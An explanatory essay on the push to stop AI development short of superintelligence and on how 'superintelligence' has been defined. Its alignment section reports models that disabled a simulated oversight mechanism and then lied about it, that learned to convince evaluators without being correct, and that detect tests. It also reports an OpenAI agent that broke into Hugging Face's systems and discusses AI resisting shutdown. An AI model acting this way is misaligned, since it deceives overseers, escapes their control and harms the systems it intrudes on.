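# Superintelligence and the option of stopping short of it: definitions, thresholds and a managed world of very capable AI

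## The question and the background it needs

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several large technology companies want to build it. A loose alliance of scientists, legislators and campaigners proposes that humanity keep building and using very capable AI, including systems at or above expert level in many fields, but stop short of superintelligence.

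*Keep the Future Human* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, sets out one of the fullest versions. Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. He would "close the gates" to superintelligence and also to AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive tasks). He would still allow what he calls Tool AI, which may be highly autonomous, very general or extremely capable. With great care, a system could combine two of these traits, but never all three.

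Aguirre argues for waiting in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay. If people wait, they can still get the benefits of superintelligence later, once someone has shown how to build it safely. If they rush and get it wrong, they may not get a second attempt. Aguirre admits that waiting would delay cures for diseases. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that waiting would do much more harm than he allows, because the AI that could help design a deadly virus could also help design a universal vaccine, and advanced AI might help avert other threats, from asteroids to failing power grids. So Aguirre's argument holds only if tools below the line can deal with most of those threats, or if the threats are small compared with the danger of superintelligence itself.

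Members of the alliance disagree about whether to stop superintelligence permanently. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent US ban. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter of October 2025, calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed safely and the public strongly supports it. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, doubts that anyone can prevent superintelligence and wants to delay it to 2040. Andrea Miotti argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that reaching superintelligence more slowly does nothing about the threat of extinction. Miotti runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that drafts legislation for a ban.

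### Three separate questions

Any stop, permanent or temporary, needs a threshold, which raises the questions of where it lies, whether anyone could detect it before a developer crosses it, and whether societies could agree to stay below it. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Governments could sign a treaty in good faith and a laboratory could still cross the threshold without noticing. Even if researchers learned to measure exactly how close AI systems were to the threshold, a rival country could ignore the measurements.

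In *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Sam Raus (2026) objects that superintelligence has no technical, scientific or legal definition, and concludes that a ban would halt the improvement of AI models altogether. The lack of a definition is not enough to support that conclusion. Legislators often cannot define the thing they fear, so they regulate a measurable stand-in, or proxy, as they do when they set speed limits to prevent dangerous driving. Raus's objection holds if every available proxy is either so broad that it forbids ordinary progress or so narrow that it misses superintelligence.

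Seeing the threshold in time is hard because developers learn much of what a model can do only by testing it after training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis on which more than 100 experts worked, warns that models now commonly distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could escape notice before release. Progress could also be fast. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one still. He called this an intelligence explosion, and the modern term is recursive self-improvement. If Good was right, AI might go from comfortably below the threshold to far above it in a short time. David Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) concluded in October, on early evidence, that AI could not yet do so.

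Sceptics find international agreement the least believable part of a ban. Raus doubts that China would abide by one, and expects a domestic ban only to hold America back. Des Browne, a former UK Defence Secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition, because no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control. But a government that expected to control superintelligence, and to do so first, would not share the interest in prohibition that Browne assumes.

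### How developers make a frontier model

An AI model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Frontier models are the most capable ones of their time. Bengio and colleagues explain that developers build a neural network, a set of simple processing units arranged in layers, and let it learn its abilities from examples rather than programming them by hand. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. When the network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does better next time. The finished weights are, for practical purposes, the model, so anyone who has the file containing them has the model's capabilities.

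Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through the network. With text, the network mostly learns to predict the next fragment of a passage. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model with broad knowledge but no consistent way of responding to users. Post-training then prepares the base model for use. Its most important method is reinforcement learning, in which the developers' software rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Sometimes the rewards are based on which answers people prefer. For mathematics and programming, they can be based on automatic checks of whether an answer is correct or code passes its tests.

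The second kind of reward matters a good deal for superintelligence. There is some reason to expect a system that learns only by imitating people to level off near their ability, but that reason doesn't apply to a system that learns from checked results. The standard example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that the company DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, by Deni Ellis Béchard in Scientific American, retells the story. The program used no human games, played itself millions of times, and within days beat earlier versions that had already defeated the best human players. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and most human work has neither, so the example shows that human ability is not a natural limit where success is easy to check, but it shows little about other kinds of work.

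Compute means both the chips and the amount of calculation they perform. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to make a model. Developers can count it in advance, which makes it an obvious proxy for capability, and Aguirre's chapter assumes caps on compute as a barrier to superintelligence. But the proxy has become a weaker one. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from compute used when the model runs. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and in one experiment the same model scored far better on mathematics and science questions when researchers allowed it more steps. The capability of a fixed set of weights therefore depends partly on how much compute is used to run it.

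Capability also spreads through distillation, in which developers train a cheaper "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some have got good results from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot advance the frontier, since it needs a teacher that already exists, but it means many others may be able to reach a capability threshold soon after the leaders do.

### Agents, and why there can be so many

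An AI agent pursues a goal by planning, acting, checking the result and acting again, whereas a chatbot answers and waits. Developers turn a model into an agent by adding software, called scaffolding, that gives it a memory, a web browser and control of a computer. In autumn 2026 an engineer at the AI company Anthropic asked its model Claude Fable 5.2 to design an operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model directed more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, and the resulting system starts up on a laptop and has its own windows, file storage and network drivers.

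A developer can run a thousand AI agents after training a single model. Training is very expensive, but it happens once, and the developer can then load the same weights onto as many chips as it can get, each serving many requests at the same time. Human experts, by contrast, each take decades to train and cannot be copied.

The number of possible copies is growing quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold by mid-2026 could do 4.6 times as much agent work as those sold by mid-2025, according to the Russian technology site ixbt.com (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026). Peak arithmetic speed rose only 2.6 times over that year. Agent work capacity grew faster because it depends heavily on memory and on traffic between chips, which improved more in the newer hardware. These figures are calculated, and when Epoch tested one chip with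 a real model, it delivered about half the predicted output. Elliot Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models.

A single copy of an AI system might do no better than a good human specialist, while a million copies, working day and night and sharing their results, might outperform any human institution. Whether such a population counts as superintelligence depends on the definition.

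### Alignment and loss of control

Alignment is the effort to make an AI system behave as people intend. A misaligned system tends to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society at large. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. First, the training signal may be a poor stand-in for the real aim. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more correct. Second, the model may learn the wrong lesson from a good signal. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

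The serious concern is loss of control, in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for this. The systems must be able to undermine control, for example by hiding what they do or copying themselves to other machines. They must tend to use that ability, whether through misalignment or because somebody tells them to. And people must deploy them where they have the access to do harm. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Such tests are better evidence of ability than of tendency, since the instruction invited the behaviour.

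Experts disagree widely about how likely a severe loss of control is. Some find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the problem first. They also interpret specific incidents differently. In the summer of 2026, during a test of autonomous agents, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Miotti cites this as a warning of what fully autonomous swarms could do to governments. Raus treats it as a cybersecurity problem that companies should address with better defences and the state by enforcing existing laws.

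The prospect of losing control also separates this debate from earlier ones about dangerous technology. Browne believes superintelligent AI could improve itself, replicate itself and resist being shut down, whereas a nuclear weapon is an instrument that can do none of these things.

### The strongest systems in December 2026

The best public models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, now do things that few people expected so soon, but they still fail at work that a competent employee handles every week. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196* that in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Fable 5.2 has also solved two open problems in theoretical physics, and it controls a simulated two-armed robot better than most AI systems built for that purpose. Yet Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good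 are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own daily work, none met the standard it sets for its employees. Mowshowitz judges in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. Such uneven abilities are commonly called "jagged", and Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", in his One Useful Thing post *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*.

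### How the question became practical

For decades superintelligence was a subject for philosophers and novelists. In 2025 and 2026 it became a business goal and then a target for legislation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described the company as "before anything else" a superintelligence research company (quoted by Miotti in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has predicted superintelligence within years. Microsoft has a Superintelligence Team, but Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes the goal as AI that works within limits and tends towards particular domains. That is closer to Aguirre's Tool AI than the name suggests.

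Opponents organised at about the same time. The Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), and it drew more than 50,000 signatures (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter 65*). The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and the former Obama adviser Susan Rice. The institute also published a US poll, in which 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development (Chase Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". If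 he counted everyone outside the 5%, he overstated the result, because a person can dislike the lack of regulation and still want America to build superintelligence first.

Legislators followed in September 2026. The MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the UK on 8 September, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described the movement in both countries the same day. Sanders and Casar presented their bill later that month. Some employees of the leading AI companies supported it, but it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The Associated Press, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times), expected AI safety to be central to Trump's talks with China's president, Xi Jinping, that same week. Sanders compared the task to the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan worked out with Mikhail Gorbachev. Trump had just told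 the United Nations General Assembly that artificial intelligence would be renamed "super intelligence", a name that would then cover both the technology Sanders wants to regulate and the one he wants to ban.

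## What "superintelligence" has been taken to mean

"Superintelligence", the name Trump chose, was already a technical term. Philosophers and computer scientists had used it since the 1990s for a machine far more able than people, and the idea dates from around the 1960s. They broadly agree on this description but disagree about which people the machine must outdo, at which tasks and by how much, and about whether it must be able to act on its own. A government that wants to stop just short of superintelligence has to settle these differences, because some machines meet one definition and fail another.

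### Cleverer than the cleverest person

Good (1966, sometimes dated 1965) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that would "far surpass" even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, so it would have to outdo whoever is best at each one. His argument for an intelligence explosion requires much less. An AI that far surpassed every engineer at designing machines could start the explosion even if it wrote bad novels and misjudged people. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

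The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, relaxed Good's standard slightly. He defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The fields he listed were social skills, wisdom and creative work in science. "Practically every" allows the machine to fall short in a few fields, but the ones he listed rule out a machine that excels only where success is easy to score. Bostrom left open whether the intellect is conscious and what it consists of. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. In an online answer posted that August, *FAQ* (1998), he used "greatly outperforms" instead of "much smarter than", which moves the test from what a mind is like to what it achieves.

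In 1998 he also ruled out organisations. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but he held that they "are not intellects" and that they do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the definition most people now quote: any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The comparison is with "humans", where the earlier definition had "the best human brains". Read strictly, this is an easier test, since a machine can greatly exceed most people at chemistry and still be a mediocre chemist. Bostrom did not quantify "greatly".

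Later writers have defined superintelligence in similar terms. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, define it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang has since become head of AI at Meta.) A page later, their executive summary sets a lower bar, AI "surpassing humans in nearly every domain". The inconsistency matters little to their argument that rival states will sabotage a threatening AI project, since a state would act on its own judgement of the threat and not on a definition. It would be a serious problem in a statute, because several generations of models might meet the weaker definition before any met the stronger one.

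### Faster, more numerous or smarter

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three ways a machine can exceed people. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. In Bostrom's example, one running at ten thousand times the speed of a brain could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The outside world would seem very slow to it, so it would gain most on purely mental work and less on work such as biology experiments, where it would have to wait for cells to grow.

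A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. *Collective superintelligence*, a wiki entry by Leo and Pablo on the Effective Altruism Forum, follows Bostrom's book in requiring that the whole vastly outstrip "any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. Bostrom has changed his mind about firms and scientific communities, which he now counts as collective intelligences, though not yet as superintelligences. This makes the collective test much stricter than the general definition. To qualify, the million copies of a very capable model that a developer could run at once would have to do far better than existing research institutions, not just better than a person.

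A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. Bostrom compares this difference to the one between people and other animals. People can do things that a chimpanzee cannot, even if it is given more time.

According to *Superintelligence 5*, a study guide to that chapter, Bostrom holds that the three forms have different "direct reach", because each suits different tasks, but the same "indirect reach", because any of them could eventually build the others. If he is right, a rule that forbade only machines of superior quality, but let people run very large numbers of fast ordinary ones, would merely delay the machines it forbade. Nobody has tested the claim, which assumes that a large population of human-level minds could discover whatever it lacks by working on the problem.

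Numbers may not help that much. The guide gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person working ten times faster finds it ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one. In the discussion below the guide, a commenter who had counted significant advances on four historical lists reported that the number per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed how science is organised. Another, who had worked on graphene, replied that the easy discoveries are made first. In that field a simple early experiment won a Nobel Prize, and each later experiment was far harder than the last. The counts don't show which explanation is right, but the difference matters for AI. Copies of one model can share memories and goals, so they might avoid the organisational problem, but they would still find each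 discovery harder than the last.

### A scale with no people on it

All of these definitions use human beings as the measure. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter, his doctoral supervisor, tried to do without them. They began from an informal idea, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

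Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π (pi) is the agent, any rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment μ (mu) is anything that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a maze, a game of chess or a simulated stock market. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward that π collects in μ.

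K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that simulates it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which is 1/1,024 for a 10-bit program and about one in a million for a 20-bit program. Simple environments therefore count for much more, which builds in Occam's razor, the rule that simpler hypotheses deserve more belief. The symbol Σ sums over all environments, and the result, Υ (upsilon), lies between 0 and 1.

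Suppose the sum covered only three environments, with programs of one, two and three bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent that collected the whole reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the others would score 0.5, while an agent that collected half the reward in all three would score 0.4375. The specialist ranks above the generalist, although most people would probably call the generalist more intelligent. Even when the formula covers every environment, a single score doesn't show how uneven an agent's abilities are.

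No one can compute the score. To be sure of K(μ), a researcher would have to rule out every program shorter than the shortest one found. Some of those run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will stop. So the researcher can find a short program for an environment but cannot, in general, know that it is the shortest. The sum also has infinitely many terms.

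The score also depends on the choice of programming language, because that choice determines the length of the shortest program. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that for any agent a computer can run, there is a language in which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Legg and Joel Veness had built a workable approximation of the measure in 2011. They chose one very simple language, generated random programs in it, and measured how much reward various learning agents collected in a limited time. Their test can compare small learning programs, but the ranking still depends on the language they chose.

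The formula is still useful for thinking about the word "super". The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that no real computer could run, and nothing about the formula suggests that humans score anywhere near it. The formula also doesn't set a score at which superintelligence begins. To set one, someone would have to measure people too, and then decide how far above them a system must score to count as superintelligent.

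### Ladders and scorecards

Legg was also among the researchers at Google DeepMind who, with Meredith Ringel Morris, published *Levels of AGI* in 2023. They wanted a scale that people could use. Each level is a share of human performers that the system must beat:

| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
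| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile |
| 4, Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human |

Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so they judge its written English only against that of fluent, literate speakers. They rate narrow systems, which do a clearly limited task, separately from general systems, which can handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They call a general system at Level 5 artificial superintelligence. They rate autonomy on another scale, from tool to independent agent, because people can choose to use a very capable system as a tool.

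Percentiles make the lower levels much clearer than "human-level" does, but they can't distinguish between systems that outperform everyone, because they measure how many people a system beats and not by how much. A system slightly better than the best human at everything would reach Level 5, and so would one a thousand times better, although only the second clearly meets Good's definition.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) proposes a different kind of scale. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, it uses ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of intelligence tests. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them,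 vision, hearing and speed. Each counts for at most 10% of the total score, so exceptional skill in mathematics cannot make up for a poor memory. The scorecard therefore handles uneven abilities better than Legg and Hutter's sum does. But the same cap prevents it from identifying superintelligence, because a system that scores 100% might be barely AGI or far beyond it. For superintelligence, the paper uses Bostrom's wording.

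In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre objects to talk of "human level" AI because people differ enormously at any given task, and an AI will be far above them in some respects and far below them in others. He also recalls a leaked contract in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. He defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth and adaptability) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks), all at or above top human capability. No human being meets this standard, which describes what a large group of leading experts would have if someone could combine them in one mind.

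Aguirre defines superintelligence as far surpassing human capabilities in all domains and outperforming "collective human expertise". As a bare minimum, he suggests picturing many AGIs that are each better than the top human expert, run at a hundred times human speed and coordinate extremely well. Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence, a machine much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, might therefore describe only AGI in Aguirre's terms. Aguirre's proposal would forbid both, but legislators who borrowed his definition of superintelligence without his ban on AGI would leave a large loophole.

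### Where the definitions part

The table compares the definitions on the four choices where they differ. The last column gives what each definition's wording requires, not what its author may expect such a machine to be like.

| Definition | Compared with | Breadth | Margin | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, ultraintelligent machine | the cleverest individual | all intellectual activities | "far" | not required |
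| Bostrom, 1998 | the best human brains | practically every field | "much" | not required |
| Bostrom, 2014 | humans; for the collective form, existing organisations too | virtually all domains of interest | "greatly" | not required |
| Legg and Hutter | no one | every environment a computer can simulate | none set | must act to gain reward |
| Morris and colleagues, Level 5 | every human | a wide range of non-physical tasks | any lead | separate scale |
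| Hendrycks and colleagues, superintelligence | humans | nearly all cognitive tasks | "vastly" | not required |
| *A Definition of AGI* | a well-educated adult | ten abilities | a match is enough | not required |
| Aguirre, AGI | top experts | roughly all intellectual tasks | a match is enough | required |
| Keep the Future Human, superintelligence | all human experts together | all domains | "far" | not stated |

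The threshold for superintelligence probably depends most on whom the system is compared with. People do very little important work alone. Large teams build aircraft and run clinical trials with the help of libraries and computers, and a system could beat every member of such a team at every part of the job and still do worse than the team. A definition based on individuals therefore sets the threshold earlier than one based on all of humanity working together. Stopping at the earlier threshold is safer, but it rules out machines that human institutions could still check and, if necessary, overrule.

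How broad a system's abilities are depends on which tasks are counted. Suppose "nearly all" means 950 tasks out of 1,000. If the 50 failures are things like identifying smells, the system is superintelligent for all practical purposes. If they include carrying out a plan for six months and noticing when a colleague is lying, it may pose little danger. Two people who agree on the percentage can still disagree about whether the system is superintelligent, because neither has a principled way to decide what counts as one task.

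Chess is one of the few fields with a natural unit for measuring the margin by which a machine exceeds humans. In the Elo rating system, a player rated 800 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point per hundred games, and the best programs are rated roughly that far above the world champion. Most readers would accept that margin as "greatly exceeds". Legal advice and scientific creativity have no such unit. An evaluator could count errors, hours saved, or problems that only the machine can solve, and each count might give a different margin.

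People disagree about whether a superintelligence must be autonomous, depending on what they fear. A machine that only answered questions, but answered all of them better than anyone alive, would meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence but fail Aguirre's test for AGI. People who worry about AI escaping human control have reason to exclude this machine because it does nothing by itself, but those who worry about one company or government gaining overwhelming power should include it, because the owner could follow its advice. A practical reason to include it is that the right scaffolding could make it autonomous very soon.

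### Learning and competence

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019), an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that the standard definitions since Good confuse the ability to learn with existing competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly, and an expert intelligent for already being able to do the work. The two are so closely linked in humans that the confusion rarely shows. But an expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still produce brilliant solutions, and everyone would still call that person intelligent.

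AI developers routinely separate learning from use by training a system and then releasing a fixed version that does not change as people use it. A game-playing program trained with rewards plays just as well after the rewards stop. Many copies of a system can gather experience in parallel, and the developer can pool what they learn and send it out as an update.

Drexler distinguishes competence from learning because he thinks confusing them hides ways of controlling AI. People who assume that a highly competent system must also be learning will conclude that it must be changeable and therefore potentially unstable. If a system can be highly competent without learning, people can use such systems in fixed form while closely monitoring the separate process that does the learning. His larger proposal, a world of many specialised AI services, builds on this distinction.

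Defenders of the older definitions can answer that learning is itself an intellectual activity. Good's machine surpasses us at all intellectual activities, so it must surpass us at mastering a new subject, and Drexler himself writes that the ability to learn is a capability. If they are right, the older definitions are imprecise but not wrong. More recent definitions include learning explicitly. Morris and colleagues count it among the general system's tasks, and Aguirre's AGI must learn efficiently and apply what it learns in one field to another.

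A definition of superintelligence that requires both learning and competence would exclude a frozen system that was already superhuman at everything, though few people would feel safer because it couldn't learn. A test of present competence alone would miss a system that knew little today but could master any field in a week. A regulator would do better to test learning and competence separately and treat a high result on either as a warning.

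Since 2019 the line Drexler drew has also become harder to find in practice. Agents now keep notes, so they can reuse what they worked out earlier without any change to their weights. A laboratory that releases an improved model every few months is also learning, even though each release is fixed. This second point fits Drexler's view better than his opponents', because he expects rapid improvement to come from the whole research process rather than from one machine rewriting itself. Someone who checked one model at a time against a definition of superintelligence could therefore miss improvement in the process as a whole.

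### Whether "super" is only more equipment

Other critics accept that AI will outperform people but deny that it will be more intelligent in any deep sense. Faster processors, bigger memories, many copies and instant sharing of knowledge are real advantages, but in their view a mind with all of them would still perform the same mental operations as a person, just as a crane lifts in the same sense that an arm does. They think that describing AI as having thoughts no human could ever have encourages fatalism. The danger they see is an ordinary fault that engineers can look for, such as a badly chosen goal, in a system that acts within milliseconds and controls a power grid.

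Turing's work gives the objection some support. A person with enough time and paper could calculate anything a computer can by carrying out the program's steps by hand. In principle, then, people can solve any problem a machine can, but this matters little in practice. A modern AI chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. A person doing one operation a second would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of its work, and would still not know what the calculation was about.

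Bostrom already concedes half the point, since he counts speed alone as a form of superintelligence. He answers the other half by comparison with animals, writing in *The Transhumanist FAQ* (2003) that speeding up a dog's brain, however much, would not produce the equivalent of a human intellect. Critics can reply that humans differ from dogs in having language and general reasoning, and that a creature with those has nothing further to acquire. This reply is serious, but there is no good evidence for it. Only one species has reached that stage, and humans may be no more able to tell what they lack than a dog is.

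The critics also propose a test, under which a machine's result is noise and not intelligence if the machine could not explain it to a motivated person with unlimited time. Chess is a counterexample, because a program can win with a move that nobody can explain except by saying that the alternatives lose. The four-colour theorem is another. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by using a computer to check well over a thousand cases, more than anyone could reasonably check by hand, and mathematicians came to accept the proof because they trusted the checking. People who want to supervise a very capable AI may likewise have to check its results without understanding them.

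The dispute matters most for where a threshold could be set. If the critics are right, superintelligence differs from today's AI only in degree, so there is no natural boundary and any threshold is a convention. If the quality form of superintelligence that Bostrom describes is possible, there may be a real boundary, but people below it might not recognise it.

### How the word came loose

Companies began to use "superintelligence" as a product name before anyone had built one. In a public letter of July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone, to help people pursue their own goals, create things and become better friends. Rivals, he wrote, wanted to use superintelligence centrally to automate all valuable work. The letter sets no level of ability. "Personal" refers to who directs the superintelligence, which is not part of any of the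 earlier definitions.

Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence" relaxes the requirements of both breadth and autonomy, since it has limits and leans towards particular domains. When Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it in November 2025, his main example was medicine, where Microsoft's diagnostic system had solved about 85% of a set of hard published cases and practising doctors about 20%. The doctors had to work without search engines or reference books, so the figures exaggerate the system's lead over doctors in normal practice. Even if it kept its lead in a fair comparison, the system would be superhuman but narrow on the DeepMind ladder, and it would not meet Bostrom's definition, which includes wisdom and social skills.

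Trump then dropped the requirement of superiority. In his speech to the United Nations on 22 September 2026, he complained that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake" (MeriTalk, *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*). The next day Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, wrote that the president was trying to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. A week after the speech, Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directing federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official letters, websites, reports and policy papers.

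In his order on "Super Intelligence", published in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, Trump praises systems that help Americans do what was previously impossible. But for now the order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which is roughly any machine-based system, including an email spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set.

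The order has had little legal effect so far. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) advises companies that it changes no statute, places no duty on private parties and carries no penalty. But the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a definition for Congress that reflects the capabilities the order praises. Those capabilities are ways of amplifying what people can do, and they involve no comparison with a human being and no margin of superiority over one. The order does not require the White House to publish the proposal. If Congress adopted a new definition, it could change which products fall under every law that now refers to artificial intelligence.

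Trump's public statements have gone further than the order. On 8 October he posted that the White House considers anyone who uses the old term "THE ENEMY". When a Fox News presenter kept saying "artificial intelligence", he announced that the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the new term mandatory. He did not say who would have to use it, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*.

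Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) warns of confusion with the researchers' meaning. This confusion could hurt campaigners for a ban the most, because voters who learn that "super intelligence" answers questions on a government website may see no reason to prohibit it. The Sanders and Casar bill targets AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or could disempower humanity, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). Federal officials who write about the bill now have to use "Super Intelligence" both for the AI it would ban and for AI it would not, such as spam filters.

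## Which real systems would count

A spam filter isn't superintelligent under any definition, and a machine that did all mental work far better than the world's experts combined would be superintelligent under every definition that has a cut-off. Systems that exceed people in one respect and fall short in another are harder to classify, and some of them already exist.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

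The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in finite time. In September 2026 a large team of AI agents proved that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company started work on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. It ran copies of an internal model, significantly more capable than its public GPT-6 Astra, as agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group. Staff told some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove the opposite. When nearly 100 agents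 solved a related problem about frictionless fluids in about 50 hours, staff moved agents from the other prize problems to this one and gave them that solution to build on. Partway through, staff also switched to a better-trained version of the model, and they used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect useful ideas from each group and pass them to others. A group of about 10,000 agents produced the proof after 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

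Whether this was a superhuman achievement depends on whether we credit the model or the team of agents. The run is weak evidence about the model, meaning one set of weights, because OpenAI did not report what a single copy could have done with more time. The case is stronger for the team, which did in four days what mathematicians had failed to do in 90 years. But the agents built on earlier work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the method to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain who had built a flow that breaks down by stacking infinitely many well-behaved layers. Their construction needed a force that was not smooth, and the agents appear to have supplied the missing step of keeping the force smooth as well.

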